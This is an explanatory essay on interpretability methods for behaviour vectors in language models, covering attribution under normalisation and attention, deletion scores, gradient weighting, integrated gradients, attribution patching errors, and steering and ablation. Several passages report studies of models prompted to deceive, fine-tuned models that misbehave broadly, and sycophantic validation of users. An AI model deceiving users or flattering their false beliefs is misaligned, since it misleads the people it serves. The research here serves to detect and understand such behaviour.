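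A text's score is also inflated if the text helped to build the vector, as *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) shows. If the vector comes from an average over n texts, that average contains a/n, where a is the activation of the text being scored. The dot product of a with the vector therefore includes ‖a‖²/n, which is the text's similarity to itself. For an activation of length 40 and a set of 50 texts, this adds 32 to the dot product whatever the text is about. Rebuilding the vector without the text before scoring it removes this term.

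### What normalisation and attention do to the sum

The sum is exact for the residual stream, but most components don't read the residual stream directly. They read a normalised copy of it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the usual formula:

LN(a) = γ × (a − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activation's entries, and γ and β are learned numbers for each entry. The difficulty is σ. It depends on the whole activation, so each component affects how much every other component counts after normalisation.

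A simpler version that only divides by the activation's length shows the effect. Component A writes (3, 0) and component B writes (0, 4), so their sum is (3, 4), which has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). Along u = (1, 0), A scores 0.6 and B scores 0. Without B, the activation is (3, 0), which normalises to (1, 0), so the projection rises from 0.6 to 1. Adding B therefore changes the projection by −0.4, even though B's score is 0. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this dynamic zero-sum, because making one component's output larger scales all of them down.

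The opposite error occurs when a component gets a large score but doesn't change the normalised activation. For example, if the residual stream is (3, 4) and a component adds another (3, 4), the projection doubles but the normalised activation stays the same. *READ* (2026) found that this matters in practice for a video model, where between 32% and 44% of the direction used by the classifier lay along the residual stream itself. A small change along the stream affects only its length.

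The usual workaround is to hold σ constant at its value from the full run, which makes the contributions add up again. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) did this for the difference between two logits. The scores of the embedding and all the layers summed to within 0.04 of the true difference of 4.31.

Even when the scores add up to the correct total, an individual score may not match the effect of removing its component. Baroni and colleagues tested this for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. For each head, they computed a score for the correct next token's logit with σ frozen. They then subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, recomputed σ and measured the change in the logit. On average, the score differed from the measured change by 49% of the size of that change. In a version of GPT-2 they had retrained to work without the division by σ,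 the difference was zero. A control model with the same amount of retraining but normal LayerNorm had a difference of 58%, so the retraining alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Another option is to design the model so that the sum is exact. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Just before the output, it rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of concept vectors and a remainder. The output layer is linear, so each concept's contribution to a logit can be calculated exactly. This covers only the last step, because ordinary transformer layers still determine how active each concept is.

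Splitting a head by source token makes a similar simplification by treating the attention weights as fixed. Suppose a head gives weight 0.8 to token P and 0.2 to token Q. Their value vectors correspond to +1 and −1 along u, so P scores 0.8, Q scores −0.2 and the head's total is 0.6. If the head could no longer attend to Q, P's weight would rise to 1 and so would the total. Q's effect on the total is therefore 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, twice its score.

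A token can affect where an attention head attends without supplying any of the information the head moves. For example, the word "professor" might make a head attend more strongly to the user's false claim. Attribution with frozen attention weights would then give all the credit to the claim, with none for "professor". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method to capture such effects by explaining the attention weights themselves.

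### Where a high projection comes from

A high projection at a token may have little to do with that token itself. By the middle of the network, the activation there also contains information that attention layers have moved from earlier tokens.

In Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs, any difference in projection at the reply must come from the word "honest" or "deceptive" in the system prompt. One of their methods scores each token separately, so they can display the scores as a heatmap. In a heatmap like this, "reclassified", from the reply about Pluto, could stand out as strongly deceptive, even though the same word appears in the honest version.

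Splitting heads by source token solves only part of this problem. The split identifies the position that a head read from, but the activation there may already contain information from other positions. Popovič and Färber note that earlier research found that models gather information about an entity at the last token of its name. A high score for the end of "Jackie Shroff" could therefore also depend on the first name. To find the original source, a researcher would have to trace the contributions back through every layer while freezing the normalisation, attention weights and MLP gates.

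### Changing the prompt and measuring the projection

A more direct way to find the source is to change the input. Let P(x) be the projection at a chosen layer and token when the prompt is x, and let x′ be the same prompt with one passage deleted or replaced. The passage's deletion score is

D = P(x) − P(x′).

The model recomputes everything for x′, including σ and the attention weights, so D is the total effect of the passage on the projection, compared with the chosen replacement. If a researcher replaces "deceptive" with "honest" in the system prompt and the projection at "reclassified" falls, the method attributes the drop to "deceptive". Each passage requires a separate run of the model.

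In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison to study why models refuse. They wrote 213 sets of closely matched prompts. Each set has one prompt the model should refuse because it can't know the answer, one it should refuse because the request is unsafe, and a control for each that it should answer. For example, a prompt might ask for a fictional target's phone number, and its control would name a target whose number the model can give.

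Son and colleagues averaged the change in activation between each type of refusal and its controls. They then projected this average onto a direction specific to refusals from lack of knowledge, which is the same as averaging the deletion scores of the words that trigger refusal. The scores stayed near zero until the last layers, where they became positive for refusals from lack of knowledge and negative for safety refusals. The opposite signs at the final layer follow from how the direction was constructed, so the lateness of the separation is more informative. The separation also appeared late when they took the direction from several earlier layers.

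Components can be scored in the same way. Son and colleagues ranked attention heads by their contribution to this direction and removed the top ten. The projection fell substantially more than when they removed random heads. This suggests that the ranking identifies heads that help produce the projection, but it doesn't show whether the projection produces the refusal.

A deletion score depends on what replaces the deleted word. Removing the word outright shifts every later token to a new position. A padding token avoids the shift, but Madsen and colleagues point out that ordinary next-token models aren't trained to treat padding as missing information, so it may disturb the model in unrelated ways. Steerling-8B, by contrast, was trained to fill in masked tokens, so its mask token has a learned meaning close to "no information here". For other models, a natural alternative such as Son and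 colleagues' matched wording is probably safer, but the score then measures the contrast with that particular wording.

In leave-one-out scoring, the researcher replaces each token in turn and measures what changes. *Deep Noir* (Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a small Llama model steered to classify emails as spam or legitimate. The replacement is padding, and the measurement is the change in the steering effect, which is how far the added vector moves the gap between the logits for the two labels. Words such as "refinance", "smtp" and "online" increased the effect for spam, as did parts of the prompt's template, such as "classification:", which contain no information about the email.

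Other recent methods measure a token's effect on the response itself. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by how much the response's probability changes without the information in that token. *DeltaTrace* (2026) masks all the tokens of interest together, measures how much less probable a fixed answer becomes, and divides the change among those tokens. Unlike a deletion score against the vector, these measures include influences on the output that bypass v. If a token scores highly on the projection but barely changes the output, that suggests the vector is not tracking the behaviour.

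Leave-one-out scores fail in the same way as the but-for test when causes are redundant. If "professor" and "expert" can each raise the projection from 0 to 3, and having both raises it no further, both score 0. If the projection rises to 3 only when both words are present, each scores 3 and the scores sum to 6. Bobe and colleagues describe their method under the heading of Shapley values, but a Shapley value would average a token's effect over all combinations of the other tokens, giving each word 1.5 in both cases.

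### A case with a known answer

In a real model, it is hard to tell whether an alignment score is wrong because of frozen quantities, a poor baseline or something more basic. A model with only two numbers in its hidden state, (a, b), and no normalisation or attention removes these complications. Input feature X1 writes (1, 0) into the hidden state, feature X2 writes (0, 2), and the output that measures the behaviour is y = 2a.

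Every behaviour-on example in the contrast set contains both features, and every behaviour-off example contains neither. The average hidden state is (1, 2) with the behaviour and (0, 0) without it, so the difference of means is v = (1, 2), which has length √5. The projections are

X1: (1 × 1 + 0 × 2)/√5 = 0.447

X2: (0 × 1 + 2 × 2)/√5 = 1.789

They add up to 2.236, the full projection when both features are present.

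| | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to (a, b) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Projection on v | 0.447 | 1.789 |
| Share of the projection | 20% | 80% |
| Effect on y | 2 | 0 |

Removing X1 lowers y from 2 to 0, even though X1 has only 20% of the projection, while removing X2, which has the other 80%, leaves y at 2.

The arithmetic is correct, and the other ways of scoring don't help. The cosines are 0.447 for X1 and 0.894 for X2, so X2 still comes first. Subtracting the behaviour-off average changes nothing because that average is zero. Deletion scoring gives the same numbers as the sum, so removing X2 from the input lowers the projection by 1.789.

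The failed assumption is that the model uses the whole vector. The output depends only on a, but v also has a large component along b. If the output were y = a + 2b, it would change in proportion to the projection onto v. X1 would then have an effect of 1 and X2 an effect of 4, so the shares of 20% and 80% would be correct.

A better contrast set could have prevented this error. If X2 appeared in half of the examples on each side, its contribution would cancel and v would be (1, 0), giving X1 a score of 1 and X2 a score of 0. But a researcher would have to suspect X2 in advance to balance it. With the original contrast set, v and the alignment scores would be the same whether the output were 2a, a + 2b or b, so a researcher can't tell from the scores alone which feature matters. They would have to examine the output, for example by taking its gradient or by removing a feature and measuring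 y.

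## What does weighting the score by the model's gradient add?

The gradient of an output Y gives, for each entry of the activation, the rate at which Y changes when that entry increases slightly and the others stay fixed. In the two-number model from the previous section, where y = 2a, the gradient is (2, 0), and the zero shows that the output doesn't depend on b. The dot product of the gradient with a unit vector is the slope of Y along that direction. An alignment score measures how far something moves the activation along the behaviour vector, and the slope along that vector measures how fast Y changes with that movement.

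In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used slopes like this to test image classifiers. To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, they trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images. They used its weights as a vector for "striped", then computed the slope of the zebra logit along this vector for many zebra pictures. Their TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the fraction of pictures with a positive slope.

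Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrained the vector, typically 500 times, against different random images, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. But the score uses only the sign of each slope, so a concept with a tiny positive slope on every picture scores 1. The slope can also be positive for a picture without stripes, because it measures the effect of adding them.

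### Estimating the effect of an ablation

Dupre la Tour and Mossing combined the slope with the amount of the direction present to find the SAE latents that made a model write a particular completion. Mean ablation tests a latent's effect directly by setting the projection on its direction to the average and measuring the change in the log-loss L. This takes a separate run for each direction, and their SAE has about 2 million latents, so they estimated the change instead.

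Let a be the activation, ā its average over many prompts and d the latent's direction, with length 1. Ablation moves the projection from a·d to ā·d. A first-order Taylor expansion treats L as a straight line over this interval, so the change in L is roughly its slope times the distance moved. If g is the gradient of L with respect to the activation, the slope is g·d and

change in L ≈ (g·d)(ā·d − a·d) = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d).

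If the slope is −0.5, the projection is 3 and the average projection is 1, the score is −(−0.5) × (3 − 1) = 1. Ablating the direction should then raise the log-loss by about 1, making the completion about 2.7 times less probable. A positive score means that the direction made the completion more probable. One backward pass gives g, and scoring each additional direction then takes only a few dot products.

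Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this score over the tokens of the prompt. Some directions would support almost any answer, so they also compute the score for a second completion that lacks the behaviour, subtract it, and average the difference over many pairs of completions.

### What could cause a completion and what did

The three directions in this invented example would each come first under a different score:

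| Direction | Slope of the log-loss | Projection above average | Gradient-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A has the steepest slope, so adding it to the activations would raise the completion's probability the most. But it was no more active than usual, so it can't explain why the model wrote the completion this time. C has the largest projection but doesn't affect the output. Only B was both active and influential. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend computing the score on completions the model itself sampled, because the aim is to explain what caused them.

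*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) tested how much the gradient improves on activation alone. It ranked the latents of an SAE by average activation and by activation times gradient, using reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly. Zeroing the ten most active latents left 92% of the answers exactly right, while zeroing the top ten by the gradient-weighted score left 51%. That score estimates the effect of zeroing a latent, so the result mainly confirms that the estimate works. It also shows that many of the most active latents hardly mattered to the answers.

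One reason is that some latents mostly register what is in the text. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gave each latent an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate the latent match the tokens its direction promotes. The output score measures how probable those promoted tokens become when the latent is amplified on a neutral prompt. Few latents in two Gemma 2 models scored highly on both. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones. One early latent responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it only made the model repeat "school". The output score measures the effect of a large change instead of a gradient, but it supports the same conclusion, that how active a latent is is a poor guide to its influence on the output.

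### Two case studies of misaligned models

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied their score to two models with unwanted behaviours. After being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, the first also misbehaved on unrelated topics. The second sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it should not have. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad completions from the first model and 148 from the second. For each model, they selected the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. For comparison, they also selected the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, aligned one.

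They then steered with each latent, suppressing it in the misaligned model or adding it to the aligned one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. In both studies, more of the latents chosen by attribution could change the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

This supports gradient weighting, but some of the advantage could come from the paired completions, since the attribution score compared good and bad completions from one model while the activation score compared two models. Steering also can't confirm that a latent caused the original completions, because it tests whether the latent could produce the behaviour, which is what the slope alone estimates.

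The same latent ranked first in both studies. Steering with it also had the strongest effect, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. In ordinary text, it was most active on heated political argument, and steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory answers, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature. Someone who had run only the first study might have called it the misalignment direction. A direction with a high attribution score matters for the behaviour being studied, but it may represent something much more general.

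### Tracing the gradient back to the inputs

In the two-number model, X1 writes (1, 0), X2 writes (0, 2) and the output is y = 2a, so the gradient is (2, 0). We trace the gradient back to an input feature by taking its dot product with what the feature writes. This gives X1 a score of 2 and X2 a score of 0, which are their true effects.

Weighting the alignment scores by the slope along v gives a different answer. The unit vector along v is (0.447, 0.894), so the slope of y along it is 2 × 0.447 = 0.894. Multiplying each projection by this slope gives

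X1: 0.447 × 0.894 = 0.4

X2: 1.789 × 0.894 = 1.6

The scores now add up to 2, the full change in y, but X2 still has 80% of the total. The slope multiplies every score at that layer and token by the same number, so it cannot change how the inputs rank. It can show that a behaviour vector has no effect on the output, and it can change how different vectors rank.

The 1.6 correctly measures the drop in y when we subtract 1.789 units along v from the full hidden state, which moves it from (1, 2) to (0.2, 0.4) and lowers y from 2 to 0.4. Removing X2 gives (1, 0) instead and leaves y at 2. The results differ because v mixes the two coordinates, so moving along it changes a, which X2 does not affect.

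*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* introduces a method that avoids this error by accounting for every route to the output. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies models that can sometimes report that a researcher has added a vector, such as one for "bread", to their activations. Its method, steering attribution, explains how the strength s of the added vector affects an output L, such as the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No". Each latent with activation A gets the score

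(slope of A with respect to s) × (slope of L with respect to A).

To score highly, a latent must both respond to the added vector and influence the answer. The scores add up to the total slope of L with respect to s if the latents form a complete cut, meaning that all influence from s to L passes through them and none lies downstream of another. All the latents at one layer, across every token position, form a complete cut once the SAE's reconstruction error is included. Adding scores from several layers would count the same influence more than once.

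The vector v by itself is not a complete cut in the two-number model, but v and the direction at right angles to it are:

| Contribution to y | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Through v | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Through the direction at right angles to v | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| Total | 2 | 0 |

X2 contributes 1.6 through v, but the other direction exactly cancels this contribution. A researcher who looks only at v sees just the first row. The same calculation extends to real prompts. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) start from importance scores for SAE latents and use the chain rule to propagate them back to the input tokens.

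Another result from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* shows that gradient-weighted scores still need checking by intervention. The paper scored latents in Gemma 3 27B by activation times their direct effect on the "Yes" and "No" logits. Ablating the 200 latents that most favoured "No" reduced the rate at which the model reported an added vector from 39.5% to 10.1%. Ablating the 200 that most favoured "Yes" made no meaningful difference. The score counts only the direct route to the logits, which may be why it found important latents in one group but not the other.

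### Saturation and integrated gradients

In the two-number model, the output is linear, so the slope is the same everywhere. In a real network, the slope can be zero at the current activation even though the activation matters. Suppose "I am a professor" and "I am absolutely certain" each add 1 to an internal quantity z, and agreement with the user is y = min(z, 1). With both phrases present, z is 2 and y is 1. The slope at z = 2 is zero because y has already reached its maximum, so both phrases get a gradient-weighted score of 0. Deleting either phrase alone leaves y at 1, so both deletion scores are also 0, but deleting both phrases lowers y to 0.

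This is called saturation, and it can affect any score that relies on the gradient at a single point. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) notes that gradients can shrink when a model is confident in its output, even for a token that was critical to the decision. The causes of a behaviour may therefore get the smallest scores in the clearest cases of it.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, address saturation by averaging the slope along a path. They choose a baseline input x′ and move in a straight line from it to the actual input x. The integrated gradient of input i is

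IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the output and α is the fraction of the path covered. In the example, the baseline has neither phrase, and z = 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each phrase gets 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1, the difference between y with both phrases and y with neither. This illustrates completeness, the property that attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness lets us interpret each attribution as a contribution to the change. But that contribution isn't the effect of removing the input, since removing either phrase alone doesn't change y.

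The division of credit also depends on the path. For F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is smaller all along the straight line. Shapley values give each input 1/2. Both divisions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one seems somewhat subjective.

Researchers apply the method to a token by computing an integrated gradient for each entry of its embedding and adding the results. The baseline can be an embedding of zeros or a mask token. Nguyen and colleagues take F to be the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of a dispreferred one, and approximate the integral with as few as five steps. On questions that test truthfulness, removing the tokens with the most negative scores made two models favour the preferred answer more strongly, and removing those with the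 most positive scores had the opposite effect. These results are reassuring because the integral passes through points that are generally not the embedding of any word, such as the point halfway between zero and the embedding of "professor", and the model may behave strangely there.

For a direction inside the network, the path can run from the average projection ā·d to the actual projection a·d. If only that projection changes, completeness makes the integrated gradient equal to the exact effect of mean ablation. This corrects errors caused by a changing slope, but it loses much of the Taylor estimate's speed because each direction needs its own path. In the example of the two phrases, changing both together gives the scores of 0.5, but separate paths would give scores of 0 again, since moving either phrase alone doesn't change y.

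Steering attribution also has an integrated version, which averages the product of slopes over all strengths from zero to the one used. This matters for the latents that favour "No", because many of them are most active when no vector is added and become less active as a vector is added in either direction. Their slope at zero strength is therefore a poor predictor of their response to a strong vector. With the integrated version, the top-ranked of these latents again appeared prominently, in agreement with the ablations.

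### How large the errors are

Attribution patching is the most common use of the first-order estimate inside language models. It works like the estimate of mean ablation, but takes the replacement activation from a contrasting prompt. If a is the original activation, M(a) is the output, and the replacement is a + δ, attribution patching estimates the effect as the dot product of δ with the gradient of M at a. Activation patching computes the exact effect, M(a + δ) − M(a), but needs a separate run for each component.

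The error of the estimate is

½ δᵀHδ + a remainder,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. For example, if M = x² and x moves from 1 to 2, the true change is 3. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2, and the missing 1 is exactly ½ × 2 × 1².

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared estimates with exact effects for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, the estimate for one attention head was 4.4 times too small. The head ranked 7th by exact effect but 27th by estimate, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

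Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and very little from curvature at the component itself. Baroni and colleagues found attribution patching no more accurate in their version of GPT-2 without normalisation, which had seemed a likely source of the error. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components, one of which involves saturated attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule for when this happens. A small attention weight w becomes large only once the score behind it rises by about log(1/w), which is about 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. That rise brings the weight to roughly 0.5, while extrapolating from the starting slope gives only about 0.06.

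Adding the term ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate takes one more backward pass. It reduced the error in 13 of Zhang and Wang's 14 cases but more than doubled it in the other, from 22% to 47%, because the change in activation was too large for the expansion to be accurate. Splitting the change into five steps brought that error down to 18%. On factual recall, the error stayed above 30% for all five models even with five steps. Integrated gradients did no better on the three models where it was practical. This is puzzling, because integrating along the path of a single component should converge to its exact effect. Ten integration steps may have been too few, or the estimates and measurements may differ in some way that more steps wouldn't fix.

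Averaging over many prompts, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing do, removes random noise but can leave a systematic error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that estimates for a component tend to err in the same direction from one prompt to the next. Exact measurements on a small set of prompts can correct for this. On factual completion, they reduced the error of the averages by 75–79%.

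Attribution patching is less accurate in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with activation patching in two models that control robots. In one of them, π0.5, the effects from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.089, which was not statistically significant. Attribution patching predicted that changing the directions in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of any change tested, but the measured effect was negative.

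A behaviour vector can also contain a small component along which the output curves sharply. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) removed such components from steering vectors. In typical settings, this shortened the vectors by less than 3% but reduced the curvature along them by a median factor of 4 and by up to 12. A component too small to notice in a cosine similarity could therefore make a first-order score for the original vector unreliable.

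### An impossibility theorem

Even a numerically exact attribution can leave a researcher's question unanswered. Suppose a feature has the value 2, its baseline is 0, and the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value. By completeness, the attribution must be 1. The output might rise steadily in one model, as in F = x/2, and in another rise to 2 when the feature is 1 and then fall back to 1. Both models give the same attribution, but increasing the feature slightly above 2 raises the output in the first and lowers it in the second.

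*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalised this argument to every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both properties. For any two ways the output could respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising or falling, the paper proves that no rule based only on the attribution is guaranteed to distinguish them better than random guessing.

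The theorem mainly assumes that the feature varies continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the small region the question is about. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that region with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. The proof works by adjusting the model between the region and the baseline to give the attribution any desired value.

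This is a worst-case result, and attributions might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

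Even given the theorem, integrated gradients exactly divides up the difference in the model's output between the input and the baseline. The theorem doesn't cover Dupre la Tour and Mossing's score, which is not complete in general. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Problems arise when a researcher uses integrated gradients over a large change to predict the effect of a small one, or the plain gradient to predict the effect of a large change.

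To find out what a particular change does, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and evaluating the model, repeatedly if necessary. In one example with ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect more than 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but a researcher studying a behaviour vector has only one quantity to vary, the amount of the vector added or removed.

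## What does adding or removing the vector show?

Steering and ablation test a behaviour vector by changing the model's activations while it runs. Let h be an activation, v the behaviour vector, and v̂ the vector with the same direction and length 1. Steering adds a multiple of the vector,

h + αv,

where α sets the strength. Directional ablation subtracts the activation's component along the vector,

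h − (h·v̂)v̂,

which leaves a projection of zero. If steering brings out the behaviour on prompts that don't usually elicit it, the direction can produce the behaviour. If ablation stops the behaviour on prompts that do elicit it, the behaviour needs something that the ablation took away. Neither result shows that the model normally uses the direction in this way. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies both operations to refusal, but only to test whether a direction is relevant, not to establish that it mediates refusal.

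The two-number model, where y = 2a and v = (1, 2), passes both tests. Adding v raises a by 1 and therefore y by 2. When both features are present, the state is (1, 2), which lies entirely along v, so ablation moves it to (0, 0) and y falls from 2 to 0. Neither test shows that X2, which contributes 80% of the projection, has no effect on y.

Ablation can also create a state that no input produces. With only X2 present, the state is (0, 2) and y is 0. Removing the component along v changes the state to (−0.8, 0.4) and lowers y to −1.6. No combination of X1 and X2 makes y negative.

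### What ablation leaves behind

Ablation can show that a model needs some information only if it removes that information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether it does, using probes, which are classifiers trained to read a property from activations. The models had to track a changing quantity, such as how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. Jiang ablated the direction that a probe used, then trained a new probe on the ablated activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

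For example, suppose the activation stores a value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablation leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy. If the model also relies on the first copy, its performance collapses even though the activation still contains y. If the model relies on the second copy, ablation has no effect even though the model needs y. So neither a large effect nor the absence of one is conclusive.

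Jiang instead keeps removing probe directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, removing the probe directions reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3%. In one case, the model lost almost all its accuracy, although ablating a single direction had reduced it by only 0.02%. The method can still miss information that the model stores nonlinearly.

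This problem is less severe for difference-of-means vectors. In the example, the difference of means points along (1, 1), so ablating it removes both copies. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) cites a proof that ablating such a vector removes all linearly accessible information about the concept. This holds only for activations like those used to compute the vector, so the information might still be available to the model at another token or layer.

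According to the same paper, setting the projection to zero may leave the activation at a meaningless point. One model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after ablation. If a behaviour disappears because the model no longer writes sensible text, it did not necessarily depend on the direction. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists mean ablation and activation patching among the alternatives.

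Ablation can also understate a direction's contribution. Backup heads are one reason, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues for another. Some later neurons partly cancel a direction's effect even in the normal model, and ablating the direction removes this cancellation too. If the direction adds 3 to the output and these neurons subtract 1, ablation lowers the output by only 2. No new mechanism has compensated for the ablation, although the smaller drop can make it look as if one had.

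### An edit that the model continues from

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) looked for stronger evidence that an edit changes something the model computes with. They designed a task in which the consequences of a successful edit are known in advance. The model reads a starting state and a sequence of moves, then writes the state after each move. Part of the state depends only on which moves have occurred, while the rest, a single hidden bit, also depends on their order. Two versions of the task, based on the mathematical groups Q₈ and D₈, have different rules for updating this bit.

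Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out every intermediate state, then edited its activations at the token for the current hidden bit. They added the difference between the average activations for the bit's two values, restricted to a 16-dimensional subspace, and left the text unchanged. If the model computes from the edited activation, it should apply the next move to the opposite bit.

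The next bit matched the edited state in 80% of Q₈ cases and 91% of D₈ cases. Edits of the same dimension in a random subspace, or in one at right angles to the chosen subspace, produced a match in only about 2% of cases.

An edit could also succeed by pushing the model towards a fixed answer. To rule this out, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state the same and changed the next move. The prediction changed with the move, and it matched the actual move's result more often than the alternative move's result by 57 percentage points in Q₈ and 68 in D₈. They also inserted an activation from a run whose next bit was the opposite of the one the current move required. The prediction still followed the current move in 80% of Q₈ cases and 90% of D₈ cases.

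A probe could not have established this. It could read the hidden bit perfectly at the edited token even in the original model and in one fine-tuned only on final answers, because the token contains the bit, but the same edit left those models' predictions at chance. When Shih and colleagues repeated the full training with Mistral-7B, agreement with the edited state was 93% and 94%.

The evidence is strong because the consequences of a single edit vary predictably with the move. Researchers can't test vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy in the same way, because those behaviours have no known update rule. They can instead use a weaker test and check whether steering recreates an activation that the model produces naturally.

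### Steering at natural scale

Shih and colleagues ran this test on function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translation. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the method for computing them. It finds the attention heads that do most to restore correct answers, averages each head's output over prompts that demonstrate the task, and sums the averages.

In the Q₈ model, a function vector produced the intended next state on 64% of test examples, compared with 80% for the direct edit. The two methods had fairly similar success rates but changed the activation in quite different ways. Their changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.25, and the function vector's change was more than twice as long as the direct edit's.

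In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B converted verbs from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B translated English words into Spanish. Each correct prompt contained ten worked examples, while the shuffled version reassigned the answers, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato" (cat). Steering was meant to make the model perform the task despite the shuffled examples.

As a baseline, Shih and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled run at the steering layer and every later layer. This produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts for each model. The table gives the effects of other interventions as percentages of this baseline effect, measured by the gap in log-probability between the right answer and an alternative.

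| Change to the shuffled run | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation at all later layers | 100% | 100% |
| Correct-prompt activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at natural scale | 0.7% | 1.7% |

At full strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to that length, it had almost no effect. Inserting the model's own activation from the correct prompt at that one layer also had almost no effect. Steering succeeded, but not by recreating the activation that the model naturally has at that layer when it performs the task.

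The direction may still affect the output at natural scale, even though the measured effects are small. Dividing Qwen's 54% by 77 gives 0.7%, the effect measured at natural scale, so the results are consistent with an output that responds in proportion to the vector's length. If so, the function vector works because it is so long. However, the estimates are too imprecise to establish proportionality, and both natural-scale effects are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

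When Shih and colleagues added a vector and subtracted it a few layers later, the task-specific effect of steering disappeared. It survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, which suggests that the model does not quickly convert the vector into a lasting representation of the task. They also changed which labels stood for the correct answers. The unsteered models usually followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not, so the vector was not a general signal for "correct answer".

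These experiments cover only one task and layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. The natural representation of the task may be at other tokens or layers. The heads that supply the function vector are in later layers than the one where it is added, so the natural activation at that layer couldn't contain their output. This may explain why copying that activation had so little effect.

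Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove more generally that, for almost all possible model weights, no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering does. There are only countably many prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered activation almost never lands on one of them. This also holds for difference-of-means vectors. If someone chooses a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, the two runs almost surely differ at the next.

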